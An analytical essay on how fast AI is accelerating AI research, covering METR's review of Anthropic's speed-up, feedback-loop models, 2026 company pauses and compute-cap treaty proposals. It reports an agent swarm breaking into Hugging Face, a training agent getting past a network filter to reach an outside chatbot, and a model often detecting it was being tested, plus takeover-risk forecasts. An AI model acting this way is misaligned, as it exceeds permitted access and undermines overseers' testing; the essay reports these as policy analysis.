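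The best comparison outside Anthropic is OpenAI's agents, which still fail most research tasks that would take a person a few hours. Ramez Naam takes this as a warning about benchmarks, but an unreliable agent can still save time when its failures are easy to spot. Suppose an employee gives an agent a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, this takes the employee just under two hours on average, so the work goes about 1.5 times as fast. For a six-hour task, with a 35% success rate and 40 minutes of checking, it goes only about 1.3 times as fast. The checking times are invented, but the examples show that agents that fail most of the time can speed up research noticeably, though not twelvefold.

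OpenAI's own account of its falling pretraining loss, which gives automation only part of the credit, also suggests a modest effect.

### Whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold

The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By the time that threshold is reached, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development closely. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused the increase, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

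In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

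In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. thezvi recalls that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that month gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5x.

This finding and METR's can both be true. METR's factor of two covers all causes of the increase. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, AI alone raises the pace to only 1.8 times the old rate. METR also had results from models that Anthropic finished training in September and October. METR's baseline was an average over a period that may have been slow, whereas the threshold in Anthropic's policy is twice the fastest sustained rate, which is harder to reach. A pace that has lasted for a few months also may not count as sustained.

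Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy's wording somewhat supports her view, since it requires only that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

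Whether the factor is 1.7 or 2 makes little difference to the difficulty argument. If it stayed constant, either would shorten a twenty-year delay to between ten and twelve years. A much larger reduction would require progress to keep accelerating as AI improves.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists and AI forecasters often use a simple model to see when that would happen. It describes a developer whose AI systems do all the research with a fixed stock of chips. Let A be the level of the software, meaning how much capability the developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better software provides more and better AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to A. The model then says that

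growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

where λ and β, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, measure the effect of extra research effort and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. With λ at 1, twice the effort produces progress twice as fast, and with λ at 0.5 only about 1.4 times as fast. With β at 1, each doubling of A halves the rate of progress that the same effort would produce.

Everything depends on the ratio

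r = λ / β

Each doubling of A takes less time than the last if r is above 1, because the additional research effort outweighs the growing difficulty, and more time if r is below 1. The table is based on the assumptions that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply A, and therefore effective compute, by about 1,000 without any new chips.

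| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 39 months | 15 years |

Fairly small changes in r therefore change the result from a few years to a decade and a half. For r = 1.2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 46 months. That is impossible, so the formula must stop working before then, but it could still hold long enough for AI to reach superintelligence.

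METR's finding is weaker evidence about r than it may appear. While AI is taking over research from people, the total amount of research labour rises steeply, so progress accelerates even if r is well below 1. The model applies only once that transition is complete. A company could double its speed on the way to full automation, after which each further doubling of A could take longer than the last.

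Tom Davidson of Forethought makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He says METR's findings made him expect full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but made him only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He describes a loop with three stages, in which better models provide more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. He thinks the recent evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour.

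He also answers people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up. If research labour didn't increase much, the same effort must have produced more progress than before, which strengthens the last stage of the loop instead. This answer works only if the change lasts. His own example of easier progress is reinforcement learning, and developers can't repeat its cheap early expansion.

### Experiments that thinking can't replace

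The usual objection to the model is that research also requires computing power. Researchers have to test ideas for better training methods on chips, and a million AI researchers who share a fixed number of chips will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

A simple way to include this is to let research effort depend on both labour L and experimental compute C:

effort = L^a · C^(1−a)

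Here a is the relative importance of labour. If C stays fixed while better software multiplies L, effort grows only as A^a, and r is multiplied by a. If a is one half, an r of 1.2 falls to 0.6, and ten doublings take more than 23 years instead of 35 months. The slowdown is milder while companies keep adding chips, because C grows too, but they may add chips more slowly later this decade.

A stronger version of the objection treats experiments as a strict bottleneck, so that extra labour adds nothing. Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic now rules this out, because labour has already produced a roughly twofold speed-up without compute limiting it. He still finds it plausible that compute will become the bottleneck somewhat later, and says this was always the most credible form of the objection. He also accepts that algorithmic progress may slow if many new methods help only in ever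 larger training runs.

METR looked for such limits and saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. The details are redacted. The conclusion covers only those 12 months, so it isn't evidence against the view that compute will limit research two or three years from now.

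Better researchers can also get more out of each experiment by choosing the most informative ones, running them at a smaller scale or catching bugs early. Transformer cites research finding that AI companies use most of their research and development compute for internal experiments and producing data, rather than for final training runs. Automated researchers would therefore have a large pool of compute to use more efficiently. That allows a substantial one-off gain, but each further saving would be harder to find.

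Human expertise may also be in short supply. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that this work depends heavily on scarce specialists, such as experts in attacking AI systems, and that companies that rush it will "just produce slop". Until AI systems can replace these specialists, companies will have to wait for their work on each new generation of models.

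### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Several prominent forecasts assume that AI will soon speed up AI research substantially. Pachocki's warning that an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027 relies on AI playing a growing part in designing new models. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028.

Paul Christiano made a broader forecast in the 2026 Hinton Lectures. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself. According to the published version by Christiano and Wiblin, he thinks capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has begun to automate mathematics. He thinks this could soon lead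 to billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster. He also thinks systems far more capable than today's could exist in six to twelve months.

Christiano also sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years. He says no quantitative model can produce a probability for this, so any number is a subjective opinion.

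Others get early dates by extending the trends. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended Anthropic's automation index and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation treats the remaining work as similar to the work Claude has already taken over. Companies tend to automate the easiest tasks first, so the last quarter of the work will probably take longer than the first.

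Recent forecasts have often been too low, so sceptics can't simply dismiss these as hype. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

The best reply is that AI research is harder to check than mathematics, the field Christiano compares it with. A program can check a formal proof in seconds, but checking a new pretraining method takes a training run, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Other parts of AI research have no quick check at all, such as designing evaluations, at which models failed METR's test. So there is good evidence that AI can speed up the well-specified half of research, but much less that it can soon take over the other half. Tom Reed's point about missing training data also applies to parts of that other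 half, such as running enormous computing clusters.

This reply gives good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but it doesn't establish a long minimum delay, and even Reed expects only several extra years. If r were above 1 even with limited compute, progress would be slow before full automation but could be very fast afterward.

The next year of data from Anthropic should make r less uncertain. If Claude does a growing share of the research but progress stays at about twice its old rate, growing difficulty or scarce compute must be cancelling out the extra labour, which would suggest that r is below 1. If the rate doubles again without faster growth in compute, the forecasts of an imminent explosion will be much harder to dispute. WPXI reports that Anthropic has decided to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. This will make the comparison somewhat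 harder, because a slower rise could be due to the delay rather than the difficulty of the research.

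## Company pauses in 2026 and how quickly rivals catch up

Anthropic's six-week delay was one of several voluntary pauses by AI companies in 2026. The time such a pause gives the world depends on how far behind the other developers are. Technical difficulty has the same weakness, since it delays superintelligence only until one developer overcomes it, which makes the job much easier for the others.

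### How long a lead lasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, WPXI reports. By The Decoder's count, the median stay at the top of Epoch's index was about seven weeks, which fits his first estimate.

Amodei is an interested party, but his interests could bias his estimate of the lead in either direction. A short lead makes Anthropic's six weeks look like a large sacrifice, while a long one makes an American slowdown look safer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if Chinese companies had to advance the frontier themselves.

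Many of the strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese companies. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. This gap is shorter than Amodei's range, possibly because followers tune their models to benchmarks. Comparisons of released models also leave out any models the leaders haven't released. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to the blog Tech Trenches, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of its several-month lead.

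The price of a fixed capability falls quickly too. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of matching a given benchmark score had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those are prices for using a model. If the cost of training one falls 4.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply, a follower with only 1/k of the first developer's budget has to wait

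t = ln k / ln 4.5

years before it can afford the same result. A company with a tenth of the budget waits about a year and a half, and one with a hundredth waits about three years, provided they know how to do it.

### Why repeating a success is easier

The first developer has to find out whether a method works and pays for every failed attempt. Followers already know that a solution exists, which may have helped older models reproduce Astra's result on non-sofic groups once OpenAI had announced it. Followers can also read published papers and hire people who worked on the original. Rodriguez (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model in early 2025 that rivaled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the computing power to train it. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model only months before.

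Distillation makes imitation easier still. The follower sends many problems to the leader's model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. Suppose the follower's model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning would need an average of 10,000 attempts to produce one success to learn from, while distillation provides a worked solution immediately. A million solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost $150,000 at the $15 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

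Distillation mostly brings a follower up towards the model it copies, so it is much less help in overtaking the leader. Companies can also hide a model's reasoning, which leaves the follower with only the final answers. In his September essay, Amodei backed measures against unauthorised distillation, along with restrictions on sending advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

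Distillation also requires access to the model. If a company kept a superintelligence for internal use, its rivals couldn't train on the outputs and would probably take longer to catch up. They could still steal the parameters, and a thief with enough chips to run the model would catch up immediately. Better protection against theft is therefore one of the few ways a company can extend its lead by itself.

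### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI paused some of its training after a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The announced measures covered reinforcement learning, so pretraining may have continued.

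OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after the hold ended. Rodriguez calls the pause expensive and admirable, but adds that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause of a few weeks was evidently too short to solve that problem.

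The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It set no end date but said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

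News outlets described this as a pause in training the latest models, but the wording is ambiguous. Pretraining involves no tool use, so OpenAI could have continued it without breaking its promise. The low losses it published in November don't show whether it did, because it may have finished training those models before the pause. Outsiders depend largely on OpenAI's account of when each pause started, what it covered and when it ended.

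### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

Anthropic acted as a precaution. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

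In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if the company's safety and security work has not progressed enough by January.

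Much of Anthropic's other work continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says the company kept up small-scale research and development. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the reassigned staff are a few per cent of the company but a larger share of the people who make its models more capable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the reassigned staff include several of the most senior leaders of that work.

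Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the systems that detect misuse. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has made enough progress. Independent evaluators inside the company could fix part of this. A large pretraining run occupies a huge number of chips for months, so an evaluator with access to the computing records could easily tell whether one was under way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but thezvi thinks they have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their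 intellectual property.

### The essay and the share prospectus

Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading in November. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to protect its parameters from theft. Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, and the dates are consistent with that.

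Anthropic listed the delay as a business risk in the prospectus, because such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Amodei presented it in the essay as proof of a higher safety standard. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the prospectus is better evidence that Anthropic changed its plans, since a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

The two documents differ more over how far Anthropic would slow down on its own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that the company will pace itself only if the whole industry does, apart from letting in evaluators. He also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus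 called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases necessary to remain competitive.

Anthropic delayed unilaterally, so it will do somewhat more alone than thezvi's reading suggests. But it postponed only one training run and could keep automating its research. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

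### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Amodei also announced a limit on recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after finishing training on a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research during that time, once it has judged internal use safe. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days after a large improvement in capability and allowing a regulator to extend that period.

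Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the difference between the two. If the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets progress back by

w · (1 − 1/g)

days, measured at the new speed.

| Speed of research with the new model, relative to the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
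| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows research little while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and much more when AI is accelerating research sharply. It would cause the most delay if AI could run the whole research loop and train a successor within days. If each model had to help build the next, ten generations would take at least 140 days under Anthropic's rule and 600 to 900 days (roughly 1.6 to 2.5 years) under the proposed law. A developer could weaken the limit by making each generation a bigger step, or by improving the harness around a model that had already completed its waiting period.

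Enforcement would also be difficult, because much research serves both safety and capability. For example, a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer or more capable. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt, and that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone will check what staff use the new model for during the 14 days.

Amodei's proposed law would also require risk assessments and independent testing, and would let the authorities block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. At the end of November, the proposed speed limit had no bill or sponsor in Congress. Companies can't simply agree to wait together in the meantime, because competition law restricts some kinds of coordination. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes exempting them from competition law. According to The Times of Israel's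 *The problem with slowing down AI*, he told critics and supporters of the September essay that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules.

### What one developer's restraint can buy

A common claim is that a company acting alone can delay a dangerous capability by no more than its lead. Suppose the leader would reach that capability L months before the next developer, and then pauses for p months. If everyone else carries on as before, the world gains

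delay = min(p, L)

months. With a lead of three months, a pause of six weeks gains six weeks, but a pause of a year gains only three months. If the company that pauses isn't in the lead, the world gains nothing.

| Source of delay | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause of reinforcement learning | two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic's postponement of pretraining | at least six weeks |
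| Lead over other American companies | rarely more than a few months |
| American lead over Chinese models | rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| A technical barrier that stops everyone | possibly years; about five for the original ARC-AGI puzzles |

The formula can underestimate what a pause achieves, because rivals don't always carry on as before. A follower that relies on distillation will slow down if the leader stops releasing better models to copy. Rivals may also copy the pause. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top", and says other companies take an interest in a safety practice when job candidates turn them down because of it. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but admitting evaluators delays a company much less than postponing a training run, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay. The day before Amodei announced his delay,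 Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

Rivals may also respond by moving faster. A company that pauses can lose customers, investors and researchers to them, and OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its own safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Rodriguez adds that a month's pause puts competitors about a month ahead today, but could put them several months ahead once AI does all the research. The reasons for pausing would also be stronger by then.

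The formula also assumes that a pause halts all progress towards the capability, but postponing a pretraining run doesn't do that. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through elicitation, which achieved a great deal during OpenAI's years of nearly flat pretraining. It could even use the chips it had set aside for the postponed run. Moving staff to safety work will slow this somewhat, but the capability of its systems may rise almost as fast during the delay as before it. Conversely, OpenAI's August pause stopped reinforcement learning, but the company announced no halt to pretraining.

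In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Time gained now may be more useful, but six weeks is only about a ninth of the shorter delay he describes.

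A law that bound every American developer would allow a longer delay, because the limit would be the American lead over China rather than the gaps between those developers. By Amodei's figures, that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so it barely reaches the low end of the delay he hopes for. Export controls and better protection against theft might extend the lead. To gain two years, the United States would need a much longer lead than he thinks it has, or Chinese developers would have to slow down too.

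## Two answers on international agreement: "AI as Normal Technology" and a draft treaty

If the United States can hold back only while it leads, a longer delay requires other countries to hold back too. Two documents from 2025 take opposite positions on whether governments should try to arrange a joint delay. In "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly and think drastic restrictions could make things worse. The other document is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

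### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they reject the common picture of it as something like a separate species. They don't mean that AI is minor, since electricity and the internet both transformed the economy.

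They base their forecast on the stages by which a technology spreads. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these stages with software. New methods, such as language models, come first, followed by products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters then use the products, for instance to make simple apps. Adaptation comes last, perhaps with extremely personalised software.

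Each stage happens on its own timescale. For example, factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about 40 years after the first central power station, once owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods around many small motors.

Benchmarks measure only the first stage. Narayanan warns of a big gap between models and products, and says that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. A model that gets a task right nine times in ten does well on a test, but no company would let it run payroll unattended. OpenAI's research agents, for example, do much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest.

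The argument is persuasive for hospitals, courts and most offices. It is much weaker for AI companies, where superintelligence could emerge before the rest of the economy has adapted. Anthropic's researchers don't need a regulator's approval to use a new model, and METR found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled within about a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to doubt that research will accelerate so much. In July 2025 they asked in their newsletter, now also called *AI as Normal Technology*, whether AI could slow science down. They described a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists produce far more papers without making proportionally more progress. Anthropic may be a mild example, since its staff report a gain in productivity far larger than the twofold gain in progress that METR found. But doubling the rate of progress would still be a large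 acceleration.

### Their doubts about superintelligence

Another of their posts, *AGI is not a milestone*, has the subtitle "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". If that is right, a treaty designed to stop development just before a dangerous threshold relies on a threshold that doesn't exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to discuss power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People have become far more powerful over the past few thousand years with much the same brains, because they acquired better tools and institutions. People will also have AI tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use it rather than with unaided people. They also think there is little room to improve on human performance at some important tasks. For example, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly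 teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

In 2026, AI improved most strikingly in mathematics, where chance doesn't limit how well anyone can prove a theorem the way it limits election forecasting. The comparison with people who use AI is also reassuring only while those people contribute something. If an AI works better without them, their employer will be tempted to remove them.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but she objects to what they infer from this. AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but *ai is not normal technology*, the forum version of her essay, argues that this doesn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because a gradual start could still lead to a very unusual end.

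### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for several possible futures and to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage from harmful uses of AI and recovering from it quickly. This puts much of the protection outside the model. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message regardless of which model wrote it, whereas a request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal to the model whether the purpose is fraud.

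"AI as Normal Technology" argues that restricting who may develop AI would concentrate it in a few organisations and create single points of failure. It also warns, in oliviahelens's summary, that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. According to Aalborg University's summary for its students, the paper considers existing institutions sufficient to maintain human control. However, a review in Jotwell, which covers recent legal scholarship, points out that the paper's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

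They have kept to this position. In September 2025 they added a companion guide to the essay, according to a reposted copy of *AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor presented the argument again in January 2026, at an event announced in Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026).

Resilience is good policy on almost any view of AI, but it works best against harms that people can recover from, and MIRI's researchers expect some harms to be irrecoverable. They also argue that attackers may be ahead for a while even where defenders would eventually win. For example, AI could help attackers find holes in critical software before defenders have used AI to close them all.

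### What the draft treaty would prohibit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its central rules concern training compute:

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | prohibited |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
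| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | no restriction on its size |
| More than 16 H100 equivalents in one place | only in a monitored facility |

The ban would apply to training runs far below the frontier. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the upper threshold, and even two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four or five times the threshold. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be catastrophic.

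The limit on chips, equivalent to 16 H100s, makes secret training slow. Those chips would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Suppose each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its maximum at low numerical precision. Sixteen would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. To find larger clusters, governments would trace the supply chain, monitor electricity use, protect whistleblowers and carry out inspections. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to check whether the chips were training a new model or only running an old one.

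The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in a permitted training run would have evidence of banned research. The ban would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

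Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, members could take other action to disrupt a project. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions to stop nuclear proliferation.

They set no end date for the restrictions. Members might lift them once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and had agreed on which methods work. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they want an agreement that can last for decades.

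### How much difficulty the treaty assumes

Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how far away superintelligence is, but that a few more years of rapid progress might be enough to reach it. They want development to stop early because nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be much more intrusive.

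But the treaty does depend on superintelligence being fairly difficult to build. Developers must still need either a great deal of computing power or new research, and governments must be able to restrict both. If someone could build superintelligence on 16 chips with published methods, inspectors would have little chance of preventing it. Scher and colleagues believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if implemented at once, but warned that advances in AI could undermine it.

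The treaty and the difficulty argument therefore rely on some of the same facts. An agreement is easiest to enforce when superintelligence requires enormous training runs, which is also when the world has the most time before superintelligence arrives, even without an agreement.

### Arrival forecasts and what they measure

People who expect a long wait can cite the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert expects AGI in 2050, and its median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expects it in 2047. The institute's standard for AGI is demanding, because the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

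Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Taken at face value, these medians imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an unconditional median somewhat later. The institute itself has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The difficulty argument also depends on a lower bound for AGI's arrival date, which a median doesn't provide.

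In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus gave earlier dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first milestone requires an AI to pass a few specific tests, including one on an old video game. The second also requires it to pass a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and to assemble a model car.

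Scher and colleagues, by contrast, cite median expert forecasts ranging from 2028 to 2033 for AI that can automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes a faster scenario, in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Not all of its authors considered those dates the most likely. thezvi writes that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

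Most of these dates are not forecasts of superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes nine months because the AIs doing the research quickly improve their successors. That step could take many years if improvements become harder to find or if progress has to wait for new chips. Adding a fixed number of years to an AGI forecast therefore makes little sense.

The forecast date for AGI isn't a reliable earliest date for superintelligence. Metaculus's second question requires physical dexterity, and a system could far exceed people at mathematics, programming and strategy before it could build a model car. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to halt development before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research, so by their reasoning governments might have to act in the early 2030s even if superintelligence is forecast for 2040.

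### How a compute cap leaks

Governments find it easiest to regulate AI when progress depends on scale. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that laws in the United States, Europe and China largely relied on the assumption that it does. He wrote when people were saying that gains from pretraining were running out. Pretraining has since improved again, but such laws would still fail to cover progress that doesn't depend on scale.

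A fixed compute cap becomes less strict every year as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor e each year, then after t years a run at the cap can achieve what would have taken

e^t

times as much compute when the cap came into force.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold (research mostly stopped) | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| 3-fold | 243 times | 59,049 times |
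| 6-fold | 7,776 times | about 60 million times |

If efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a training run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the original efficiency, about half of what Grok 4 used. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, it would be equivalent to about 16 times what Grok 4 used. MIRI has elsewhere suggested gains of at least 16-fold a year, and at that rate a run at the cap would match Grok 4 in little more than two years.

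Leading models may need relatively little compute to train. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has since said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have stopped those models. The draft treaty's cap is at most 100 times lower, and efficiency gains would close that gap in about four years at threefold a year, or in under three years at sixfold.

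Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year, but they would have to lower the limit on chips as well. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, one H100 will be able to do what 16 do now in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues say that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they consider doing so morally undesirable. A single discovery could be worse than the trend because it would give little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold.

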